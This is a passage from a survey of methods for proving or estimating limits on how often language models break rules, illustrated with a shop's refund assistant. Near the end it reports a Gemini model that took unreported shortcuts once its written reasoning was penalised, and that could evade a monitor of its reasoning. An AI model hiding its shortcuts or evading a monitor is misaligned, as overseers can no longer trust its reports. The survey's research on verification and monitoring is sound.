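1. It takes the most probable reply, finished or unfinished, that it has not yet resolved.
2. If the reply is unfinished, it runs the network once and adds every possible next token.
3. If the reply is finished, a checking program decides whether it breaks the rule.
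4. The verifier updates the limits and starts again.

Suppose the verifier has found rule-following replies with a total probability of 70% and rule-breaking replies with a total probability of 10%. The remaining 20% could follow or break the rule, so the probability of a violation is between 10% and 30%. These limits are valid whenever the verifier stops. Wadhwa's team proved that no other order of exploration can resolve every reply above a given probability in fewer runs of the network.

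The experiments covered five open models and three tasks, with 300 prompts per task and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Most of the prompts had deliberately adversarial contexts. A prompt counted as "safe" if the reply was at least 90% likely to follow the rule, and as "risky" otherwise. For toxic language, the verifier proved that 142 prompts were safe for Qwen3-4B and 54 were risky, and it left 104 undecided. For Llama-3.3-70B, it proved that one was safe and 279 were risky. Across the five models, it found 7.6 times as many risky prompts in this task as a verifier that drew sample replies with the same maximum budget.

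Even a "safe" prompt may thus produce a violation one time in ten. The method would have to explore much more of the tree to prove a limit of one in a million, and this becomes very hard for long replies. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, a 300-token reply made up of these tokens has a probability of

$$0.9^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

The verifier could check billions of such replies and still leave almost all the probability unresolved. The proof also depends on the checking program. For toxicity, this was a trained classifier, so the limits apply to replies the classifier flags, which may differ from those a person would call toxic.

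Wadhwa and colleagues also combined their method with sampling. If the prompts are a random sample from some distribution, the share that the verifier proves risky gives a lower confidence limit on the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a test of privacy leaks, five models completed lists of names and email addresses from Enron's emails. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky for each model. The verifier calculated the limits for each prompt without sampling, so the 95% confidence level accounts only for the random choice of prompts.

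In code completion tests with two models that reason before they answer, the researchers sampled the reasoning and applied the verifier only to the answer that followed. When the reasoning contained a secure draft, the answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these risks.

### An agent in a small world

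In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) verified models acting as agents in situations simple enough to describe with a few numbers. They described each task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next.

The software turns the starting state into a prompt and asks the model for an action. It repeats this for every state that the action could lead to, until it has covered all the states the model can reach. With a fixed random seed, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A model checker can then calculate the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

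In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares to reach a frisbee, and four of the squares are holes. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five small models tested had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a conventional program trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero, but it could reach only four states and the frisbee was at least six moves away, so it could never complete the task.

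This proof covers the language model's behaviour in every state it can reach, including rare ones. It works because the model's choice depends only on a short, standard description of the current state. But the shop's assistant reads free text, so each possible message would create another state.

The shop could show the model only a form. With 1,000 possible refund amounts, 20 reasons and a yes or no for approval, the form would have 40,000 possible states. At one second each, the software could try them all in about 11 hours. But if the decision depends only on those three fields, the shop could also write it as ordinary code and use the model only to help the customer fill in the form. The method is more useful if the model has to plan a series of actions that would be difficult to program by hand.

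### A limit that holds for every prompt

None of these methods gives a limit for every message that a customer could write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtained one by comparing the main model with a much smaller guide model. The guide has trained only on text about the intended subject, such as medical questions, and it never sees the customer's prompt. The system works like this:

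1. The main model $L$ writes a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The guide $G$ calculates how likely it would have been to write $y$.
3. The system accepts the reply if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN_y}\, G(y)$. Here $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $k$ is a threshold that the deployer chooses.
4. If the system rejects the reply, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total. After that, the system declines to answer.

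Let $M$ be the complete system. For every prompt $x$ and every reply $y$,

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The proof has two cases. If $L(y \mid x)$ is above the limit in step 3, the system never outputs $y$. Otherwise, each attempt produces $y$ with a probability of at most $2^{kN_y}\,G(y)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts. The bound doesn't depend on $x$, so it holds for every prompt.

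For example, take a 20-token reply, with $k = 2$ and one attempt. If the reply is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of one quarter, the limit is $2^{40} \times (1/4)^{20} = 1$, which is no restriction. If the reply is off topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1%, the limit is about $10^{-28}$.

Each limit applies to only one exact reply, but an off-topic answer can be written in countless ways, and their probabilities add up. Emde's team suggest that a company that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one such answer a year should aim for a limit of about $10^{-9}$. But if 1,000 different forbidden replies each had this probability, the total would be one in a million, or about 300 violations a year.

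Adding the limits for all off-topic replies of a given length gives $2^{kN} \cdot T$ times the guide's probability of writing an off-topic reply of that length. With 20 tokens, $k = 2$ and one attempt, the total is below one in a million only if the guide writes such a reply less than once in about $10^{18}$ replies, which sampling can't show. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total, and instead report the highest limit among the replies in an off-topic test set.

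The medical test combined Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million weights. When the probability of every reply in the off-topic set was limited to at most $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15% of good medical answers. On a medical benchmark, a question counted as correct only if Llama-3-8B got it right and the system accepted the correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a limit to 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

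The proof is possible because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this also means that the system can't check whether a reply fits the question. A guide trained on tax questions would find "once a year" equally likely whether the user asked how often to file a tax return or how often to shower, though it is a sensible answer only to the first. Emde's team also expect that a guide usually won't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. This method could therefore make it hard to get a particular recipe or poem out of the shop's assistant, but it would do little to enforce the warranty rule, because "your screen is covered" and "your screen is not covered" are both on topic.

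### A probability that a verdict is right

The word "guarantee" can also mean something much weaker. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which deals with plans that a model writes for robots, uses "probabilistic guarantee" for an estimate of how likely a judgement about one plan is to be correct.

A language model first judges whether the plan follows a rule written in English, and explains why. A small network then maps the plan and the explanation to a point in a ten-dimensional space. Training separates the points where the judge was right from those where it was wrong. The correct answers used in training come from a model checker, which checks each plan against a handwritten logical version of the rule.

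For a new plan, the system finds the nearest group's centre, $c^*$, and the distance to it, $d'$. It then looks at 400 other plans with known answers, called the calibration set. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \Pr[\,\text{plan belongs to the group of } c^* \mid \text{its distance to } c^* \le d'\,]$$

If 200 of the calibration plans are at least as close to the centre and 194 of them belong to its group, the estimate is 97%.

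In one example, the judge wrongly classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoid pedestrians". The system gave a 97.1% probability that the judge was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied. Across four kinds of robot task, the system's verdicts were correct at least 90% of the time, including for a drone and a legged robot it had not been trained on.

Yang and colleagues describe the number as a "statistically calibrated probability estimate", which is more accurate than "guarantee". The formula assumes new plans come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and it does not include a margin of error. With 194 correct out of 200, the true share could easily be anywhere from 94% to 99%. The estimate also averages over all the plans closer to the centre than the new one. If the system makes more mistakes near the edge of a group, the estimate will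 overstate the chance that plans there are correct.

A shop could use such a number to decide which of an assistant's planned actions an employee should review. The number measures the reliability of the check, not the assistant's behaviour, so it would not put an upper bound on how often the assistant breaks a rule.

### Carrying a result from one text to another

Laufer and Kleinberg's standard for matching a finite automaton may offer a way to go beyond the tested cases. Under this standard, a model's predictions must differ by at most $\epsilon$ after any two texts that leave the automaton in the same state.

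Suppose this holds for the card-number rule, and that $\epsilon$ limits the difference in the probability of any next token or group of tokens. The shop then needs to measure the probability of a sixteenth digit after only one text that ends in fifteen digits. If it is 0.01% and $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the probability after every other such text is at most 0.11%, so one measurement would cover all prompts, including a fraudster's.

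It is hard to show that $\epsilon$ is that small for every text. Laufer and Kleinberg introduced a measure of how well a model separates valid from invalid continuations, Myhill-Nerode Divergence, and tested their framework on transformers they had trained on artificial languages. Measurements on a sample of texts can show that a model matches an automaton well on those texts, but they can't rule out an unusual text where it fails. A proof would need a verifier that covers all texts leading to the same state, which brings back the problems of verifying large networks.

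### Estimating what is too rare to sample

If a proof isn't possible and billions of tests are too expensive, the shop may still want to know whether the chance of a violation is one in a million or one in a billion. Ordinary sampling can't distinguish the two, because 10,000 tests would almost certainly show no violations in either case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate such probabilities.

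Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for it. Suppose one customer message in a million contains a wording that always fools the assistant. The shop could write 1,000 test messages, half of them with this wording, and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. It would find about 500 failures, which gives the right rate:

$$\frac{500 \times 0.000002}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

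The method has to find the wording first, though. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs using gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output.

Activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an example of the failure, records the network's internal numbers for ordinary inputs and estimates how often more extreme combinations would occur. One version splits the numbers from each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

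The researchers tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one when given random strings of a certain type. The true probabilities, which they measured using 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

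Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found problems with both methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. They also point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice.

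Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an event requires six steps and each has a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The method estimates the probability of each step separately by gradually moving the network's internal numbers towards values that produce the event. Its estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation, but their errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low.

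Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu found that extrapolation did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it usually overestimated. A shop worried about leaked card numbers might therefore prefer extrapolation. Both methods give only an estimate for a small model and a single token, with no proven limit on the error.

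Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger commercial models and asked how risk grows with the number of queries. Instead of recording only whether a query produced a bad response, they measured the probability that it would. If query $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ queries is

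$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The largest of these probabilities tend to rise as the number of queries grows, and after a suitable change of scale they lie close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values from a small test and extended it to a much larger number of queries. In tests on requests for information about dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

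Across all the test sizes, 34% of these forecasts were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't safe enough. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. A shop can use the method to detect signs of a problem that 1,000 clean tests missed, but not to prove that no problem exists.

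### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Inputs | Randomness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | Average over the tested distribution | Choice of input and sampling of tokens | Upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence |
| Model checking of a shortened tree | One prompt | Sampling among the kept tokens, for a few steps | Exact for the tree, but only a lower limit for the model |
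| Upper and lower limits on replies | One prompt | All sampling at temperature 1, up to a maximum length | Proof, often with a wide gap between the limits |
| The same limits for sampled prompts | A distribution of prompts | Sampling of tokens and choice of prompts | Lower limit on the share of risky prompts, with 95% confidence |
| Finite decision process | Every state the model can reach | Chance events in the environment, with the model's seed fixed | Proof of the exact probability |
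| Domain certification | Every prompt | Sampling of tokens | Proof for each exact reply, but not for all forbidden replies together |
| RepV | Plans similar to the calibration set | Choice of plan | Estimate that a verdict is right, with no stated confidence |
| Matching an automaton | Every text in the definition, sampled texts in practice | The model's next-token probabilities | Estimate, unless someone proves $\epsilon$ for every text |
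| Rare-event estimation | A specified distribution | Choice of input, with greedy decoding | Estimate with no proven error limit |
| Forecasts from small tests | More inputs from the tested distribution | Choice of input and sampling of tokens | Estimate with no proven error limit |

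## Can a model be explained or rebuilt in a form simple enough to verify?

If the shop knew exactly why its assistant never writes a sixteenth digit, it might not need a verifier that covers every text ending in fifteen digits. Suppose one part of the network counts digits, and no other part can affect whether the next token is a digit. A proof would then only have to check the counting part. A *compact proof* uses knowledge of how a network works to be much shorter than a check of every input. That knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its answers.

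### Proving that a network finds the largest number

The idea comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small transformers on a task called Max-of-K, which is to return the largest of K numbers. The main experiment used four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, each with one layer and one attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

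Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[f(t, M(t))] \ge b$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the network $M$ answers the input $t$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so $b$ is a proven minimum for its accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is an argument, valid for every network of this design, that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on one particular network, which makes up nearly all of the proof's length. If the calculation runs the network on every input, it gives the exact accuracy, but the record is very long.

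To find shorter calculations, the researchers worked out how the networks solved the task. The attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and so about 480 times as much as a number smaller by five. It then copied the number that received the most attention, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered.

This knowledge lets a proof skip most inputs. The head's output is a weighted average of what the individual numbers contribute. From this, the researchers proved that the network must get the input 12, 40, 25, 30 right, for example, if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 12, 40, 12, 30 and 25, 40, 25, 30. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, ways to choose those three, and the calculation assumes the worst order for each.

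Replacing parts of the network with approximations makes the proofs shorter still. For example, the attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. The rows are almost identical, so one row approximates all of them. The proof must then assume the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (estimate) | Proven accuracy |
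|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how the calculation handles sums. Suppose the first of two quantities is 0 when a number $y$ is 0 and 10 when $y$ is 1, and the second is 10 when $y$ is 0 and 0 when $y$ is 1. Their sum is always 10, but each can be as low as 0, so adding the two minimums proves only that the sum is at least 0. Interval bounds had the same weakness on $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$. The better method calculates the second quantity's average for each value of $y$, adds that average to the first quantity, and separately bounds only the second quantity's deviation from its average. This works well when the second quantity depends mostly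 on $y$, and interpretability showed where it does.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the network. They measured this knowledge by counting how many numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. Without assumptions, the description takes 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. With the assumptions of the proof that checks only the simpler inputs, it takes about 16,000. Proofs of the same length also gave better bounds when the explanation fit the network better, meaning that the network's attention table was closer to a single repeated row.

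### Small errors that nobody can explain

The shortest proofs failed because they greatly overestimated the error from what the explanation left out. A network computes its attention table by multiplying several matrices together. Replacing the finished table with a single repeated row causes only a small error. But computing the table takes many operations, which would lengthen the proof, so the researchers approximated each matrix separately. They then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too loose to prove anything useful about accuracy.

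In deeper networks, the worst-case error grows from layer to layer, as interval bounds do, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. A proof could avoid this growth if someone could explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, because the errors behave like noise. In such cases, they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with arguments about what typically happens, which would no longer rule out a violation.

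Max-of-K is also an unusually convenient task. The correct answer has an exact definition, and the networks lacked multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every token's numbers separately and hold much of a language model's weights. For the shop, $f$ would be 1 if a reply follows the rule, and a proof that the assistant always complies would need $b$ to be exactly 1. No proof could have given $b = 1$ for the Max-of-K networks, because they get 0.08% of their inputs wrong.

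### A circuit that a solver can check

Instead of explaining a whole network, one can try to verify the part that does a particular job, known as a circuit. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked on circuits that close quotation marks. If a text opened with a double quotation mark, the circuit should prefer a double mark to a single one at the end. Somani had a solver check four properties over a fixed set of prompts:

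- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change the choice.
- Each connection in the circuit is necessary, in that removing it changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Small changes to the numbers that enter the final step don't change the choice.

In a model with about 8,000 weights and 128 possible inputs per task, the solver verified all four for both the quotation mark task and a similar task with brackets.

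The next model was the size of GPT-2, and finding an exact circuit in it was much harder. Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones. The first bracket circuit was correct on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third was correct on all 512 new prompts, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. A smaller circuit for quotation marks was wrong on one of 512.

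Somani therefore changed the model to make it verifiable. The starting point was a variant of GPT-2 that already used simpler functions in place of softmax and the usual activation function. The work then had four steps:

1. Further training removed the normalisation steps, which contain divisions and square roots that are hard for a solver.
2. Short programs replaced two attention heads. Each program selects earlier tokens by fixed rules about which token they are and where they stand.
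3. Somani froze every other weight and adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model.
4. A new search reduced the circuit to three connections and one of the two programs.

All four properties held on 1,280 prompts, and the checks took 67 seconds. For the fourth property there is a simple formula, because the final step is now linear. If $r$ is the list of numbers that enters this step, a token $t$ gets the score $u_t \cdot r + b_t$. Changing each number in $r$ by at most $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead of the correct token $y$ over the wrong token $t$ by at most

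$$\varepsilon \sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|$$

The choice is safe if the lead is larger than this, as it was on every prompt for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

Somani states that the proof covers only the rebuilt circuit on the listed prompts, not the mechanism of the original model. The proof also compares only two tokens, so the full model might rank a third token above both. A solver has found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. At this scale, quote closing is the only task with a verified circuit.

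Another problem is that the model can answer correctly without the verified part. Before installing the programs, Somani removed the two original heads, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Removing the installed programs gave the same result, so the model evidently had another route to the right answer. In earlier attempts, Somani had trained the whole model after installing the programs, and it learned to answer correctly without them. Similarly, the shop might prove that one circuit correctly checks for a manager's approval, while another part of the network still makes the assistant pay when it reads a persuasive email.

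A solver can also refute explanations. In a separate experiment, Somani wrote a program that seemed to explain how a quotation-mark circuit worked and matched the circuit on every example in the data. The solver found a short input on which the two disagreed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. An explanation of the refund assistant could fail in the same way, because the "Approved by" shortcut matched the rule in all 2,000 test conversations.

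For rules about meaning, the first property is the difficult one, because it requires a reference program that gives the right answer for each prompt. A few lines of code can describe which quotation mark to use, but nobody has a program that determines whether a reply about a warranty is misleading.

### Simpler networks that stand in for the model

Many explanations of large models describe a second network rather than the model's own neurons. Researchers train this network to imitate one part of the model while using only a few active units, called features, at a time. Another model then labels each feature in English, based on the texts that activate it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these second networks interpretable replacement networks. They include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the numbers that pass between layers, and transcoders,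 which imitate an MLP.

This approach seems to suit the warranty rule better, because a feature's label can refer to meaning. The shop might look for a feature labelled "overstated promises" and hold back replies that activate it. But the label would describe the stand-in, so the shop would need to know that the stand-in matches the model.

Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, the most active features described cultivating a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, the most active features described workplace culture, so a safety reviewer relying on them would have let the request through. To measure this more generally, the researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after a change using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If ten of the 20 features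 stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the index to 0.27 in the most affected layer, meaning eight or nine of the 20 features remained. After a complete rewording, the index was 0.05, or about two features. The researchers tested nine combinations of model and stand-in from five model families. In eight of them, complete rewording replaced about half or more of the top features in the most affected layer.

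Some of these changes may accurately reflect changes in the model, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word substitutions. Stable features would not prove much on their own either, because a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be stable but reveal nothing about the model.

The two researchers therefore used a neural network verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in and the part it imitates. For a transcoder $TC$ and an MLP, the claim is

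$$\text{for every } h \in H:\quad \max_i |MLP(h)_i - TC(h)_i| \le \delta$$

where $H$ is a region of possible inputs to that layer, built around the rewordings of one sentence. A small $\delta$ means that the stand-in is close to the model throughout the region. For GPT-2's existing stand-ins, the verified limits were large, especially in later layers. Loose bounds don't fully explain this, because a search for bad inputs also found larger differences there.

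The researchers retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, directly penalising the verifier's bound. This reduced the certified difference by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%. But they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that rewording would not change them, which they attribute partly to GPT-2 itself being unstable.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the region verified for the next layer. At one layer of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small. Even a complete set of such proofs would not establish what the features mean. A label such as "overstated promises" is a model's summary of example texts, and a replacement network with too few features may not represent the relevant idea.

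### Turning the model into an automaton

Another option is to convert the model into something that already has good verification tools, such as a weighted automaton. This is a finite automaton with a number on each transition. It scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each path the text could take and adding up the results. Weighted automata can represent probabilities, and standard algorithms exist for comparing these automata.

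Agarwal and colleagues set out a conversion in two stages for a transformer with one layer. The first is exact. At the last token, attention calculates

$$h_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is the information that token $i$ contributes. A program can read the tokens in order, keep one running total for the top of the fraction and another for the bottom, and divide at the end. It therefore needs only a fixed number of memory cells however long the text is, which makes it a recurrent network. Both totals depend on the last token's query, $q_n$, so the program has to start again when a new last token arrives.

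The second stage is only approximate, because the running totals can take infinitely many values and an automaton has a fixed number of states. The method builds a table with a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation, and enters the network's output for each combination. If every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ basic rows, an automaton with $d$ states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, the method keeps the most important patterns and drops the rest. With GPT-2's vocabulary, even a table limited to openings and continuations of at most two tokens would have about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries.

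The team also developed a statistical test for models whose weights are secret. It checks whether a model's outputs come from nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. Like the shop's clean tests, it could miss a rare wording that a fraudster would use every time.

An automaton suits the card-number rule, which needs only a few states. The warranty rule could need an enormous number, because the automaton would need different states for any two openings if the same sentence could be honest after one and misleading after the other. For example, "Your screen is covered" may be honest after one customer's story and misleading after another's. The shop would also have to specify which complete texts are misleading before anyone could check the automaton.

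### Writing the model as a program

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its programs work mostly by counting. For example, to check whether brackets are balanced, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

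The card-number rule takes two lines:

$$V := \#_{0,15}(\text{digit}) = 16 \qquad\qquad D := \#(V) = 0$$

The first line marks a violation wherever the current character and the 15 before it are all digits. The second accepts the text if there are no violations. If a log for one order used $A$ for an approval and $R$ for a refund above $500, a similar program could flag any $R$ before the first $A$.

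Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that has mature verification tools. These tools can check whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts only texts that the other also accepts. The general problem is undecidable, so no tool can answer these questions for every C-RASP program. The researchers also developed a search method that finds a program from examples of texts it should accept and reject. Finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each of their benchmarks, while training a transformer on some of the same tasks took up to several hours.

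This search finds a program to use in place of a transformer. The program fits the examples, but a transformer trained on them may have learned something else. Existing methods for translating transformers into programs work only for idealised designs. The benchmarks are formal languages, such as balanced brackets, in which every text clearly belongs or doesn't. C-RASP has no operation for judging what a customer will come to believe, so a program for the warranty rule would need someone to mark the misleading passages first.

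### Compiling a rule into the weights

The shop might keep its ordinary language model and compile the rule into it, so that the rule becomes part of the machinery that produces each token. Somani's program head is a small example. It selects the opening quotation mark by a fixed rule, which training cannot change because the program stays frozen.

The guarantee from such a component depends on its influence over the output. The rest of the network can outweigh a component that only adds to the scores of certain tokens. If the component can block a token regardless of what the rest of the network computes, its guarantee is as strong as that of constrained decoding but covers no more. For example, a digit counter that can block tokens would enforce the card-number rule equally well inside or outside the model.

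For the warranty rule, the compiled component would need a signal that comes on when a reply is becoming misleading. The rest of the network would have to supply that signal from what it learned in training. A proof could easily show that the component never continues while the signal is on, but it would not show that the signal comes on when it should.

### What a look inside can reveal

A shop that has no proof can still use evidence about a model's internals, which may show whether the assistant applies the refund rule or has only learned to look for the words "Approved by". Such evidence has become easier to get. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study a model's neurons directly, without a replacement network. Many had given up on neurons because a single one often responds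 to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata thinks most of these combinations make sense once you see how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. As the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the figures also aren't directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret in an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata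 now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron promoted the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two triggers with little in common. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

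*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote short descriptions of a language model's neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that the neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the language model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

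If these findings hold up, they remove one of the problems that Ladner and Althoff identified, because an explanation based on neurons describes the model itself. They don't yet provide the bounds that a compact proof needs. Loss in one rare conversation could rise far more than the 2.9% average, and a proof would have to assume the worst-case combination of all the weak activations. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a related objection in the Hindustan Times article, that even if one understands some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that this understanding is complete, because the neuron may have a different role when it fires together with others.

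The shop could use neurons to test whether the assistant has learned a particular shortcut. Suppose one neuron responds to the words "approved by" wherever they appear, and switching it off stops the assistant from paying on forged emails. That would be good evidence that the assistant had learned the shortcut. It is harder to show that the assistant has learned the right rule. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and Somani's model kept closing quotation marks without the attention heads that seemed responsible. If the shop switched off a neuron that tracks real approvals and nothing changed, that would not show the neuron was irrelevant. If the behaviour did change, other parts of the model might still do the same job in a different conversation.

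### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shop can read this more easily than it can read neurons. If the assistant writes "there is no approval entry, so I can't issue this refund" and then refuses, it appears to be applying the rule. But the network generates the reasoning text too, and training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

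Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, partly because the model had stopped writing about what it did. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

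Without such a penalty, the model has less reason to leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning, but that reasoning may still be unreliable evidence. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model of that name writes readable reasoning by default but can often evade a monitor of that reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The reasoning is therefore more trustworthy on problems that the model can't solve without writing things down. A refund decision isn't one of them, because a current model can compare $900 with a limit of $500 without any written work.

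## Would proofs about the whole system, written by AI, close the gap?

Proofs based on a model's internals have so far covered only small networks and narrow tasks. Some researchers therefore propose proving that the whole system is safe, including the software and hardware around the model and sometimes the people it affects. They expect AI to write most of the proofs.

### Programs that carry their own proof

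The most ambitious version comes from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from a 1998 thesis by George Necula. A program comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. For the shop's refund software, this would work as follows:

1. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
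2. An AI writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checking program, which the AI had no part in writing, examines every step of the proof.
4. The payment hardware runs the program only if the proof passes.

Nobody has to trust the AI, because a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line checker that can handle any proof in standard mathematics. They want chips, drones and laboratory machines to have such checks built into hardware that detects tampering.

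They expect most programs in use will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover how to do a task, and AI would then turn that knowledge into ordinary code. It could write the code directly, or use the kind of research behind compact proofs to extract it from the weights. This suits the refund software, but the shop also needs something that can talk to customers, and nobody knows how to write ordinary code that does this as well as a language model.

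The paper's subtitle calls this approach the only path to controllable AGI, AI that matches people across most tasks. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find.

The argument shows that without a proof, nobody can rule out a successful attack. A system with no known proof may still be safe, since a proof may exist that nobody has found.

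### Adding a model of the world

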